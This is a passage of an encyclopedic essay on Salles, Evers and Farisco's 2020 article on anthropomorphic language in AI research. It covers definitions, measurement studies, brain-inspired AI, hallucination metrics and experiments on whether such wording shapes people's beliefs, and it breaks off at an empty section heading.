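# Salles, Evers and Farisco on Anthropomorphism in AI

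## The 2020 article and what it means by anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism is describing or thinking of something non-human as having human traits, especially mental ones. People do it with pets, storms, cars and gods, and readily with computers. In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, a short article published in 2020, the philosophers Arleen Salles, Kathinka Evers and Michele Farisco focused on the people who build artificial intelligence rather than those who use it. They argued that AI researchers themselves talk about machines in human terms, and that this may affect both what people believe about the technology and how they judge it morally.

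*AJOB Neuroscience*, a journal of neuroethics, published *Anthropomorphism in AI* on 31 March 2020 (volume 11, issue 2, pages 88 to 95). Salles, Evers and Farisco all belonged to the Centre for Research Ethics and Bioethics at Uppsala University in Sweden and to the Human Brain Project, a large European programme of brain research and computing, as their colleague Pär Segerdahl noted when he introduced the article on The Ethics Blog. The Human Brain Project probably shaped the article, since it brought neuroscientists and computer scientists together, and the three pay particular attention to brain-inspired AI, whose designers draw on knowledge of the brain. Evers and Farisco returned to the subject as co-authors of a long review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*.

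Salles, Evers and Farisco begin the 2020 article by separating two approaches to the ethics of AI. The normative approach concerns what people should do, and the conceptual approach concerns what the key terms mean and what they take for granted. Suppose a hospital is considering whether to let a program decide which patients a doctor sees first. Whether to allow this, and who is responsible for a mistake, are normative questions. They rest on the conceptual question of whether the program decides in the sense that a nurse does, or sorts records by a score that somebody else chose. A committee that takes the word "decide" literally may look for responsibility in the wrong place.

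It is a little unclear how strongly Salles, Evers and Farisco mean this. They call the examination of concepts necessary for a productive normative discussion, but later speak more mildly of "complementing" the practical with the conceptual. Freire and colleagues, citing the article, treat conceptual analysis as a prerequisite for normative debate. The milder version is easier to defend. The same review reports that New York requires operators of AI companions to remind users every three hours of continuing use that they are not communicating with a human, and lawmakers could write that rule without settling what understanding is. Questions about blame or moral status do need conceptual analysis, because the disputed words are part of the questions.

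After discussing method, "Anthropomorphism in AI" briefly analyzes anthropomorphism and the forms it takes among the public, then examines its presence in AI research, and finally considers its possible consequences for knowledge and ethics.

### What counts as anthropomorphism

Salles, Evers and Farisco say that to anthropomorphise AI is to treat its functions as "described and conceived as characterized by human traits". But people can do one without the other. They can describe a machine in human terms without believing the description, or privately think of it as a companion without saying so. The definition joins the two verbs with "and", but anyone studying researchers' language has to be able to start from the words alone.

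In *AnthroScore*, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024) quote a fuller definition of anthropomorphism, which they credit jointly to the 2020 article and to earlier psychologists. Under this definition, anthropomorphism means ascribing "distinctively human-like" feelings, states of mind and ways of behaving to something that is not human. The word "distinctively" excludes traits such as weight and temperature, which objects also have. Cheng and colleagues then list the human-like traits as the abilities to feel emotion and pain, to act and produce an effect on the environment, and to think and hold beliefs. The second ability is awkwardly broad, since a flood also produces effects on its environment.

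As the 2020 article defines it, anthropomorphism is not necessarily a mistake. Placani (2024), in an essay also titled *Anthropomorphism in AI*, treats it as a fallacy, which may be factual (the thing lacks the trait) or inferential (the speaker has too little evidence, as when someone concludes that a robot is friendly because it waved). *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) argues instead that an anthropomorphic inference can be true or false. It adds that dismissing all behavioural evidence of mental states because people are prone to anthropomorphise would risk repeating an old error in the study of animals, which the primatologist Frans de Waal named "anthropodenial".

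If the definition of anthropomorphism includes error, calling a researcher's sentence anthropomorphic already means it is mistaken, so a critic must first show that the machine lacks the trait or that the evidence for it is insufficient. If the definition is neutral, the critic can apply the label wherever human terms occur, but must then argue separately that they mislead. The neutral definition fits the authors' wording better, though it also leaves them with more to prove.

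Animism, which is closely related to anthropomorphism, is the attribution of life or intentional action to objects and natural phenomena. Airenti (2018), in *The Development of Anthropomorphism in Interaction*, illustrates the difference with the moon. Someone who sees a face in it is only using imagination. If the moon seems to look back, that is animism, and if it seems to share the onlooker's sadness, that is anthropomorphism, because the onlooker has attributed a human state of mind to it. Airenti regards animism as a weaker form of anthropomorphism. The two often occur together, but a person may believe a river is alive or sacred without attributing a human psychology to it.

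Deliberate metaphor is harder to distinguish from anthropomorphism. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, class personification as a way of representing things, common in rhetoric and literature, and anthropomorphism as a psychological process. A poet who calls the sea angry isn't claiming that it has motives. One workable test is whether the speaker could restate the point in plain terms without losing anything. An engineer who says a thermostat "wants" the room at twenty degrees could describe the switch instead. But Cheng and colleagues, drawing on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, point out that with repetition a metaphor comes to seem self-evident and people stop noticing it. Researchers can then take literally a term that an earlier generation chose as a figure of speech.

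Anthropomorphism happens in the person who encounters an object, whereas anthropomorphic design means giving the object a voice, a name or a face so that people will perceive it as human-like. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot with eyes that backs away when someone approaches. One observer might think it is frightened and another that it is polite, while its designer, who added the eyes to make people comfortable, may attribute nothing human to it. People also anthropomorphize objects that have no human-like features. In a classic 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and the viewers saw pursuit, conflict, fear and escape.

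### Three cases

Someone whose laptop crashes just before a presentation may swear at it and call it a traitor. They know it bears them no grudge, so this would not be anthropomorphism under a definition that requires belief. Airenti thinks such definitions are fundamentally wrong. On this view, anthropomorphism arises from interaction, when an object takes the place a human partner would normally have, whatever the person believes about it. That would explain why adults curse a door that sticks but may treat the same door as a mere object at other times. The laptop is therefore a central case for Airenti. As the 2020 article explains the term, the case qualifies only because calling a machine a traitor describes it in human terms. The description has little effect on what the owner does next, which is to take the laptop to a repair shop.

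A person who strokes a whimpering social robot, a robot made for interacting with people, and tells it that everything is all right seems both to describe and to conceive of it in human terms, since comfort makes sense only for something that can feel. Psychologists who study how people perceive minds separate agency (planning, self-control) from experience (pain, pleasure, hunger), and this person is crediting the robot with experience. But the behaviour doesn't quite prove that the person anthropomorphises the robot. Some researchers hold that people also respond socially to things they do not anthropomorphise, which they call sociomorphing, and the person might simply be playing along, as an adult does with a child's doll. An observer would learn more from whether the person would feel guilty about switching the robot off. The whimper itself is anthropomorphic design by the manufacturer.

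The third case is a research paper that says a language model "understands" text. The wording is anthropomorphic, but "understands" may be shorthand for a good score on a reading comprehension test. Freire and colleagues accept such shorthand as long as the writer makes its scope explicit and keeps the comparison of functions separate from claims about underlying capacities. A paper meets that condition if it ties "understands" to a named test and claims nothing further. If it also concludes that the model will cope with unfamiliar texts as a comprehending reader would, it relies on the human sense of the word without justifying that use.

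Wording of this sort is common. For *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, researchers read the first 100 abstracts from the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading venue for research on language technology. Ninety of them referred to language models, and 36 of those ninety contained anthropomorphic terms. The researchers applied a strict standard, counting phrases such as a model "addresses" a problem, which people also say of a tax reform. "Understands" and "knows" are stronger examples. They matter more than the curse at the laptop because readers expect the sentences in a scientific paper to be literally true, whereas everybody recognises the curse as an outburst.

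### Why people anthropomorphise

In *On seeing human*, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a three-factor theory of anthropomorphism that later writers on AI still use. The theory explains both why people anthropomorphize and why they do it more at some times than at others. For example, a driver may start the car without a thought on most mornings but plead with it on a cold one.

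One factor is ready knowledge of humans. People know only what it is like to be a person, so they draw on human experience when something unfamiliar acts, particularly if it has a human feature. Chicago Booth, where Epley has taught, describes an experiment with a driving simulator. Some participants drove the car themselves, some rode in a car that drove itself in silence, and some rode in a self-driving car named Iris that spoke in a woman's voice. Those riding with Iris rated the car as more intelligent and more trustworthy than the other groups did, and their heart rates and startle responses were lower. The experimenters added the name, voice and gender together, so the result can't show which of them caused the difference. Iris also told riders what the car was about to do, which might itself have calmed them.

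The second factor is the wish to predict and control, which Epley and colleagues call effectance motivation. Treating a thing as if it had a mind gives a person a way to reason about its puzzling behaviour. People are more likely to attribute a will to a car, for example, when it won't start. In one study participants were more likely to anthropomorphise products that behaved unpredictably, and brain scans showed activity in the regions people use to infer what others are thinking.

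The third is the wish for company. People who scored as lonelier on a questionnaire were more likely to assign human traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner. That correlation could have several causes, but when the researchers induced loneliness with films and other cues, people more readily saw animals as sympathetic and considerate. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a similar experiment in which people made more aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as markedly more human-like.

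Swearing at the laptop comes mostly from wanting to predict and control it, while comforting the robot comes from a wish for company, encouraged by the robot's human-like cues. The research paper is harder to explain by these motives. The researchers presumably don't want company from their model, but they do want to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals is often the most practical way to do that. It is quicker, for example, to say that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen than to trace its code. But researchers also know how the system works, and one might expect them to rely on that knowledge instead of thinking of the system in human terms.

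There is little evidence that it does so. Phillips and de Visser suggest that a better understanding of robotic mechanisms may restrain attributions over time. But Freire and colleagues cite a study of students who spent a week in workshops programming Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Afterwards the students thought Alexa more intelligent and felt closer to it, and their ratings of how human-like it was had not fallen significantly. The participants were students rather than professional researchers, so the study is suggestive at most. The three factors also concern one person facing one object, while people inherit a scientific vocabulary from others. A doctoral student learns to write that a model "learns" long before forming a view on whether it does. This may be better explained by the anthropologist Pascal Boyer's idea that anthropomorphic representations spread because people find them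 easy to remember and pass on.

### The language of the builders

Salles, Evers and Farisco thought others had neglected this shared vocabulary. Others had already widely discussed the public's attitudes and some of their ethical consequences, particularly in connection with social robots, but had paid less attention to the anthropomorphism in "the very language of computer scientists, designers, and programmers." As early as 1976, though, the computer scientist Drew McDermott was warning colleagues that a programmer who names a piece of code UNDERSTAND may come to feel that it understands. McDermott wrote as an insider about sloppy science, and Salles, Evers and Farisco treat the same habit as a subject for ethics as well.

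Cheng and colleagues have since tried to measure anthropomorphism. They took sentences about technical artefacts such as models and algorithms, hid the artefact's name, and had a language model estimate how much more likely a human pronoun ("he", "she") was to fill the gap than a non-human one ("it"). Across the abstracts of about 600,000 computer science and statistics papers from 2007 to 2023, human-like framing rose steadily. The method measures how a sentence frames an artefact but can't show what its author believes. For example, a sentence stating that large language models "don't actually think" scored high.

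## How AI research borrows words from minds and brains

Cheng and colleagues list "learn", "decide", "plan" and "deceive" among the verbs that most distinguish sentences with a high AnthroScore, along with "understand" in papers on language technology. Several of these are standard technical terms that no author chose for effect. Salles, Evers and Farisco regard them as borrowings from psychology. Researchers in brain-inspired AI also borrow from neuroscience when they speak of artificial neurons, synapses and neural networks. Saying that a program decides likens what it does to what a person does, and calling its parts neurons suggests that it also works the way a brain does.

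Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, regard borrowing as normal in a young science, because researchers need to describe things they don't yet have words for. Chemists, for example, inherited "alcohol" from alchemists, who took it from an Arabic word for a fine powder used as eyeliner. Floridi and Nobre are more critical of the name "artificial intelligence", which they call a marketing move. John McCarthy recalled in 1973 that he had invented the term while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. An earlier collection, cautiously titled "Automata Studies", had attracted papers about automata but very little on the goal that interested him. By McCarthy's own account, the new name was also an honest description of that goal, human-level intelligence, but people easily read it as a claim that the goal has been achieved.

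### How common the words are

An AnthroScore of 1 means that a human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely to fill the gap as a non-human one. Cheng and colleagues found an average of −3.28 in a random sample of sentences, which makes the non-human pronoun roughly 27 times as likely. The typical sentence therefore still describes a model as a thing. They also found that machine learning was the only one of the ten largest subject categories to have become significantly more anthropomorphic. Part of the overall rise therefore comes from the growing number of machine learning papers.

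Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, simplified the score to the share of abstracts with at least one sentence scoring above zero. Among about 159,000 computer science abstracts, that share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and among those mentioning large language models it rose from just over 40% to 48%. Hand counts give different figures. Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025), in *AnthroSet*, cite a corpus of 4,340 sentences from abstracts and news articles, hand-labelled by Shardlow and colleagues.

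| Source | Material | Unit | Share anthropomorphic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Cheng | Computer science, December 2024 | Abstracts | 40% |
| Ibrahim and Cheng | Language technology, 2022 | Abstracts | 11% |
| *Deanthropomorphising NLP* | Language technology, 2022 | Abstracts, read by hand | 40% |
| Shardlow and colleagues, cited by Lonke and colleagues | Language technology and news | Sentences, labelled by hand | 3.7% explicit, 19.3% ambiguous |

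The estimates differ partly because some count sentences and others count abstracts. If 3.7% of sentences are explicitly anthropomorphic and they occur independently, an abstract of eight sentences has about a 26% chance of containing at least one. The rest of the difference comes largely from what counts as anthropomorphic. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), researchers told a language model to flag "AI creates content" but not "AI is used to create content", and to ignore denials such as "AI does not understand language". Under that rule, "The model answers the question" is anthropomorphic, as would be much ordinary technical prose.

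Lonke and colleagues point out that AnthroScore can hide the word that matters. In "conscious AI systems", for example, it masks the whole phrase, including "conscious". Their trained annotators also had difficulty, with agreement of only 0.39 on one batch of sentences and 0.22 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement rose to 0.92 and 0.60 when Lonke and colleagues left out the sentences that anyone had marked inconclusive.

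Anthropomorphic vocabulary is widespread in AI research and has become more common, as Salles, Evers and Farisco's argument requires, but no count shows how often it misleads anyone. Ibrahim and Cheng found some of the highest rates in papers on the ethics of language technology. This may be the most telling detail, because writers in that field are supposed to be settling the normative questions.

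### What "learning" covers in one artificial neuron

An invented example shows how little the technical term requires. An artificial neuron receives two numbers, 1 and 0.5. It multiplies each by a weight (0.4 and −0.2), adds the results, and adds a further number called the bias (0.1):

output = (1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.2) + 0.1 = 0.4

Suppose the correct answer, or target, is 1. The programmer chooses a measure of error, the loss, which here is half the squared difference: ½ × (1 − 0.4)² = 0.18. The next step is to work out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. For this neuron that quantity, the gradient, is the output minus the target, times the input. It comes to −0.6 for the first weight, −0.3 for the second and −0.6 for the bias. The program then moves each number a little way in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step size of 0.1:

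- first weight: 0.4 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.46
- second weight: −0.2 + (0.1 × 0.3) = −0.17
- bias: 0.1 + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.16

With the same inputs, the neuron now gives 0.46 − 0.085 + 0.16 = 0.535, and the loss has fallen to about 0.108. Ten such steps in all would bring the output to about 0.95. The neuron has learned in the technical sense, which means that its three numbers changed and the error shrank. A large network has billions of weights, usually passes each sum through a further function, and finds the gradients by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error through the layers, but each weight changes in much the same way.

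This resembles human learning in that past examples improve later responses. But the artificial neuron did not look for the example or care about the target, and a person supplied both. This one-neuron case can't settle whether a very large network understands anything, because a single brain cell doesn't understand anything either. It shows only that a writer who says "the model learned" is claiming very little.

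A biological neuron is messier. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) describe cells that communicate by brief electrical spikes. A spike takes so much more energy than silence that even a very active cell rarely fires in more than a tenth of the available moments. Synapses can be so unreliable that only one message in ten gets across. The artificial neuron above has no spikes or timing, and its weights never fail. In *A method for the ethical analysis of brain-inspired AI*, Farisco, Baldassarre and colleagues (2024) cite findings that one cell with elaborate branches can do the work of an entire multilayer artificial network. They think the brain is unlikely to use exact backpropagation, but they point to research on how the brain might approximate it.

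### Differences that the words may hide

Salles, Evers and Farisco see three epistemic risks in this vocabulary. It can hide how AI fundamentally differs from human intelligence, tie AI to the brain as its privileged source of inspiration, and encourage brain researchers to adopt AI uncritically as a model of the brain.

Watson (2019) shared their concern about concealment and, in *The Rhetoric and Reality of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence*, thought the likeness between neural networks and human cognition vastly overstated. Watson called the networks brittle, inefficient and myopic. A little noise, invisible to people, made an image classifier label a panda a gibbon. Networks needed enormous numbers of examples, whereas a child, as the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton remarked, doesn't need to hear "cow" 10,000 times. When somebody swapped a mouth and an eye in a photograph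 of Kim Kardashian, one network became more confident that it showed a person.

These were faults of the image classifiers of the 2010s. A language model can now often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, and Watson already conceded that doctored images also mislead people who have little time to look. An argument for a fundamental difference that rests on failures will keep getting weaker as systems improve. The difference between a weight and a synapse is a firmer argument because it doesn't depend on test scores. It is less clear whether the vocabulary hides such differences from researchers. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades and clearly saw the problem with the cow. Outsiders and newcomers are probably more at risk because they meet the word before the mechanism.

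### The brain as a model for AI

The second worry is that researchers who think of AI in human terms will overlook designs that no brain or person uses. Farisco (2021) accepted that there may be pragmatic reasons to use the brain as a model, since it is in many respects the most efficient intelligent system known in nature, but thought it self-centred to treat it as the standard.

Ibrahim and Cheng give the best examples of how comparing models to humans shapes AI research. Most language models divide text into pieces resembling words or parts of words, which makes them sensitive to spelling errors, and models that read raw bytes can avoid this. Researchers also had models reason step by step in ordinary language, although a model can instead pass its internal numerical states from one step to the next without turning them into words. Ibrahim and Cheng credit the human comparison with real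 advances, including step-by-step reasoning, and want researchers to explore both human-like approaches and the alternatives. Reasoning in words also has the advantage that people can read it.

Zador and colleagues have nearly the opposite complaint. They say that much of machine learning now builds on neuroscience that is decades old, and that only a minority of researchers look to newer findings. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for recognising images, go back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of vision in cats. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through rewards, draws on research into how animals learn. Twenty-seven researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, signed their proposal for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, which they call NeuroAI. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial beaver might have to build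 a dam and an artificial squirrel might have to jump through trees. They also want to learn from the brain's energy efficiency. By their figures, training the language model GPT-3 took over 1,000 megawatt-hours, enough to run a 20-watt human brain for more than 5,000 years.

If Zador and colleagues are right about their field, decades of talk about neurons and synapses have not tied AI very closely to the brain. The success of backpropagation suggests the same. In Ibrahim and Cheng's examples, ideas about how people read and reason seem to constrain researchers. Words borrowed from psychology may therefore matter more here than those borrowed from neuroscience, even though Salles, Evers and Farisco pay particular attention to brain-inspired AI.

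The proposal has held up only in part. In 2022 Zador and colleagues expected that scaling up existing methods would not be enough, but language models have since improved greatly, apparently with little help from new neuroscience. However, Ibrahim and Cheng credit part of that improvement to reinforcement learning, which AI had borrowed earlier from the study of minds and brains. Zador and colleagues were also more concerned with movement and perception than with language. They acknowledged that chips built to imitate spiking neurons save energy but were far less useful than ordinary chips.

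Salles, Evers and Farisco accept that neuroscience and AI help each other and should cooperate. Salles and Farisco (2024), in *Neuroethics and AI ethics*, again acknowledge the fields' long collaboration. So their disagreement with the NeuroAI camp is narrower than it looks. Zador and colleagues say that the greatest challenge is to work out which details of the brain matter for AI and which to ignore. Nobody can do that while assuming that brains and AI already work alike.

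Farisco and colleagues, including Salles, took up that task in 2024. They define an AI system as biologically inspired when biological constraints make specific parts of it realistic. This is a matter of degree and depends on which level of the brain is considered: molecules, cells, small circuits, large circuits or behaviour. A network might, for example, imitate how the timing of spikes strengthens a synapse but resemble nothing in the brain at any other level. The invented neuron above borrows the idea of weighted connections and leaves out nearly everything else. There is also no single thing called the brain, because brains differ between species and between individuals.

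Under the scheme, an author who calls an AI system "brain-inspired" would have to say which feature of the brain inspired it, and at which level, so that readers can check the claim. *Are Recent Generative AI Models 'Thinking' Thanks to 'Brain-Inspired' Design Choices?* (2026) compares the loose use of the term in AI papers to saying that aeroplanes are like birds, which is true of the wings. Farisco and colleagues also show that more realism isn't always better. Spikes may be a workaround for the poor conductivity of cell membranes, and copper wire doesn't need that workaround. Too little realism can also be a problem, because a model that reduces each neuron to a point may lack the branches that help a network learn.

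### AI as a model for the brain

Watson mostly discusses the words AI borrows from the study of brains. Floridi and Nobre discuss borrowing in both directions, and think each makes the other worse. While AI was adopting words like "neuron", "attention" and "memory", brain science was adopting "encoding", "channel", "circuit" and "signal-to-noise ratio" from computing and information theory. In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared studying human cognition to finding out how somebody had programmed a computer. Floridi and Nobre grant that this borrowing helped scientists study a very elusive subject. But they object when researchers find a brain area whose activity tracks a variable in an equation and then write as if the brain were calculating the equation. Describing minds as computers also makes it easier to persuade people that a computer has a mind.

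Watson is friendlier to the comparison and calls the attempt to explain cognition through neural networks bold and fruitful, but also gives a good reason for caution. According to the theory of predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. Neural networks and Bayesian statistics can both model this, and Watson argues that boosting can too. Boosting adds simple models one after another, each fitted to the errors left by those before it. If three different procedures fit about equally well, we can't tell from the fit which one the brain uses. Farisco and colleagues similarly point out that different circuits can produce the same activity.

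At a recent workshop described in *Artificial intelligence meets brain theory (again)*, the neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko called large language models a candidate "model organism" for the study of language, the role that fruit flies play in genetics. She said that the models' internal representations resemble those in the human brain when both process the same text. The resemblance doesn't establish a shared mechanism, but Fedorenko limits her claim to the brain's language system, which she separates from its systems for reasoning. Geneticists also use flies as a model organism without assuming that flies and people are the same. For these reasons, her use of the term is hardly the uncritical kind that Salles, Evers and Farisco fear.

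### Whether a definition makes a word safe

Floridi and Nobre think it is hopeless to reform AI's vocabulary by decree, but they expect its meaning to change as people learn more. Their example is horsepower. James Watt measured what a mine horse could lift, set the unit at 550 foot-pounds per second, and used it to sell steam engines. Today people understand horsepower simply as a unit of power.

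In medicine, a "hallucination" is a perception with no external stimulus. The word now has an exact definition in AI too. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, publishes a "hallucination rate", which is how often a model guessed instead of declining to answer, among the questions it could not answer correctly.

Anyone who reads only the name may take a rate of 60% to mean that 60% of a model's answers are false. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines the other 8. Its rate is 60%, because it guessed wrongly on 12 of the 20 questions it didn't answer correctly. A second model answers 50 correctly, guesses wrongly on 20 and declines 30, for a rate of 40%. The second model has the lower, better rate but gives more false answers. The definition is clear and useful for judging whether a model will decline when it should,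 but readers may take the word to mean a different quantity.

The measured rate also doesn't explain the behaviour. Ibrahim and Cheng object that "hallucination" obscures the mechanism, which is that a language model produces likely next words, and that people apply the label by judging whether an output is useful. The measured rate mostly avoids the second objection because it depends on correct answers, but it leaves the mechanism just as obscure. The definition also relies on "guessed", another word for something people do, which would itself need to be defined as giving a wrong answer instead of declining.

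Like tying "understands" to a named test, the definition supports comparing two models' rates, but not inferring that a model has a disordered mind or that it normally perceives the world. In the student thesis *Computational Brains and Biological Computers*, Wachter Wielandt (2024) is more hopeful than Floridi and Nobre about deliberately redefining psychological terms. In *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, Fraser (2026) would prefer more specific words in science and medicine, and describes large language models as statistical tools for predicting text. That description is more informative than "intelligence", but Fraser also asserts that the software is unaware of what it is doing, which a change of vocabulary can't prove. The term "horsepower" became harmless because no buyer seriously wondered whether a steam engine was a horse, whereas people do disagree about whether machines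 understand or decide.

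## From misleading words to mistaken ethical judgements

Whether a program "understands" or "decides" matters ethically once somebody relies on the answer. In the earlier example, a hospital is considering a program to choose which patients a doctor sees first. Suppose the developers write that the program "recognises" urgent cases, meaning that its scores usually agree with the ratings nurses gave to past patients. The managers conclude that it would notice an unusual emergency as a nurse would, and the ethics committee takes their advice and lets the hospital leave the desk unstaffed. Nobody has lied, but the committee has approved something it would probably have refused if the developers had described the scores instead.

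Salles, Evers and Farisco worry about sequences of this kind. The following is a reconstruction of their argument, which they don't set out in numbered steps themselves:

1. AI researchers describe machines in human terms.
2. Those terms imply more about the machines than anyone has shown.
3. People who hear the terms, including researchers, come to believe what the terms imply.
4. Ethical assessments built on those beliefs go wrong.
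5. Therefore, conceptual analysis of the terms must accompany practical ethics.

The article supports the first premise most directly, by examining the language of AI research, and later counts of abstracts also support it. For the second, it compares machines with people and brains. Pär Segerdahl, summarising the argument on The Ethics Blog, wrote that the similarities can be "more verbal than real". This argument is conceptual, so it doesn't need a survey. But the third and fourth premises concern what people come to believe and how they then judge, which conceptual analysis can't establish. Salles, Evers and Farisco seem aware of this, since they call the consequences "potential". Betty Li Hou and colleagues, who cite the article in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, say that arguments against anthropomorphic language often rest on a "largely unexamined"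 assumption that wording changes how people perceive AI.

The conclusion also requires that analysing the terms would correct the beliefs. The hospital might do just as well by testing the program on unusual emergencies, without asking what recognition is. Still, somebody has to notice that the existing scores don't cover everything "recognises" seemed to imply, and noticing that is itself a modest piece of conceptual analysis.

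### Hype in the vocabulary

Salles, Evers and Farisco think hype begins in the language used to describe AI, before companies and journalists add to it. In Segerdahl's summary, exaggerated hopes "seem intrinsic" to anthropomorphic language, because psychological and neurological terms make it sound as if computers already worked essentially as human brains do. A press release could therefore report every figure correctly and still exaggerate by saying that a network "understands" medical scans.

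If so, to communicate research responsibly, researchers would have to explain what the verb stands for and where the machine differs from a person, as well as check the figures. They would also bear more of the blame for bad headlines, since a journalist who writes "understands" may only be repeating the scientists' word.

Such language can be useful to a seller. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with a machine learning algorithm, for $432,500, having estimated it at $10,000. Christie's announced that the portrait was not the product of a human mind. But Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) point out in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* that a Parisian collective called Obvious selected, printed and marketed the image. Obvious had apparently adapted code by Robbie Barrat, then 19, who received none of the money. Novelty may also explain the price, since Christie's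 marketed the work as the first of its kind at auction.

"Intrinsic" is probably too strong. A writer who says that a one-neuron program "learned" and shows the arithmetic is not exaggerating. Writing can also contain hype without human terms. When Hou and colleagues rewrote a magazine passage about language models to remove the anthropomorphism, the new version still mentioned the models' "runaway success". It is safer to say that human terms make it easy to exaggerate and hard to notice the exaggeration, which is enough to support the advice about communication.

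### Anthropomorphism as a fallacy

Placani, whose essay is also called *Anthropomorphism in AI*, defines hype as misrepresenting and inflating what AI can do, and regards anthropomorphism as one of its causes. One example is a robot vacuum cleaner named Sozzy, to which its designer attributed the emotions of joy, desperation, fatigue and sadness. A less convincing example is a study in which health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 patient questions, and rated 45% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic, against less than 5% of the doctors'. Placani takes this as attributing empathy to a chatbot, but the raters were judging written answers, and a reader can find an answer empathetic without believing that whatever wrote it feels empathy.

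Placani argues that seeing AI as human-like means seeing it as an agent that can act intentionally, from beliefs and desires. Current AI has no such mental states, so any moral reasoning that assumes it does is fallacious. Placani thinks the error distorts judgements of moral character, moral status, responsibility and trust. One distorted judgement can lead to another. People expect a person of good character to keep behaving well, so someone who thinks of a machine as friendly may expect the same of it and therefore trust it. In the hospital, a manager who thinks the program chose to pass over a patient may blame the program and never ask who set the cut-off score.

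Placani adds that anthropomorphism distorts how people reach a verdict, but not necessarily the verdict itself. A committee could blame the right company for a bad reason. This makes the fourth premise easier to defend but also less alarming. Since Placani counts anthropomorphism as a fallacy, every judgement that rests on it is badly reasoned by definition. It remains to be shown how many judgements rest on it, and how many would otherwise have come out differently. Placani also denies that current AI has mental states, which is open to dispute. Salles, Evers and Farisco don't need that claim, because their argument requires only that the terms imply more than anyone has shown.

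### Whether people believe what the words imply

Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, object that people who anthropomorphise generally know that the thing is not human. They compare the habit to metaphor. Someone who likens a spaceship to an ocean-going ship may mean only that both crews must carry supplies for a long voyage, and doesn't expect the spaceship to meet waves. They recommend a "constructive anthropomorphism", in which people use the human mind as a quick source of predictions about other things and then check whether the predictions come true.

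The best reply is that the third premise can hold even if nobody mistakes a machine for a person. The hospital's managers know that the program is not a nurse, but they wrongly think it shares one particular ability with a nurse. Bruni and colleagues themselves say that people who anthropomorphise take certain features to be shared. Everybody knows which features spaceships share with ships, but even experts disagree about which features language models share with people, so knowing that a model is a machine gives little protection against this mistake.

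Another reply is that people may react socially whatever they know. Bruni and colleagues describe anthropomorphism as partly automatic, set off by faces, lifelike movement and shared gaze. Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues (2024), in *All Too Human?*, cite experiments from 1994 in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, despite knowing they were machines. Placani cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that quick, automatic processes drive moral judgement, so that human terms might influence even someone who deliberately avoids them. This reply is stronger for robots than for research papers, which lack the faces, movement and gaze that set off the reaction. People can also be polite to a computer without believing anything about its mind.

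Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested belief directly. In November 2024 they assigned 470 American adults, none of them AI specialists, to watch either no video or one of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models possessed each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities mentioned in the video, so viewers were also inferring capacities it had not mentioned. A second experiment with 604 people nine months later produced the same pattern.

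This is good evidence that a short message can change what people believe about machine minds, though not by much. Ratings of emotional capacities, for example, were 2.15 in the companion group and 1.62 in the others, both near the bottom of the scale. The companion video also presented language models as potential social partners with intentions of their own, which is a far stronger claim than saying a model "learned".

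Hou and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of wording. Between January and May 2026, they gave American participants seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in a more or a less anthropomorphic version. For example, participants read that nobody fully understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do" or, in the less anthropomorphic version, "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about topics such as losing control of AI, the replacement of doctors and teachers, and whether safety testing works.

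The researchers analysed their answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. Unlike ordinary significance tests, they can provide evidence that a difference is absent or very small. Among the 718 people who read one of these four texts, the data favoured no meaningful difference between the versions on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. Another 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. Afterwards, they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, so one sitting is long enough to change some opinions.

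The result is evidence against a large, immediate effect of wording on the public. It is weaker evidence about the field's basic vocabulary, because the plainer version still contained "deep learning" and "AI". Readers in 2026 had also probably seen such terms for years, and Hou and colleagues leave open the possibility that repeated exposure has an effect. Neither they nor Chen and colleagues recruited people for being researchers or ethics committee members, the groups that matter most to Salles, Evers and Farisco, and Chen and colleagues screened specialists out.

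### Who gets the credit and the blame

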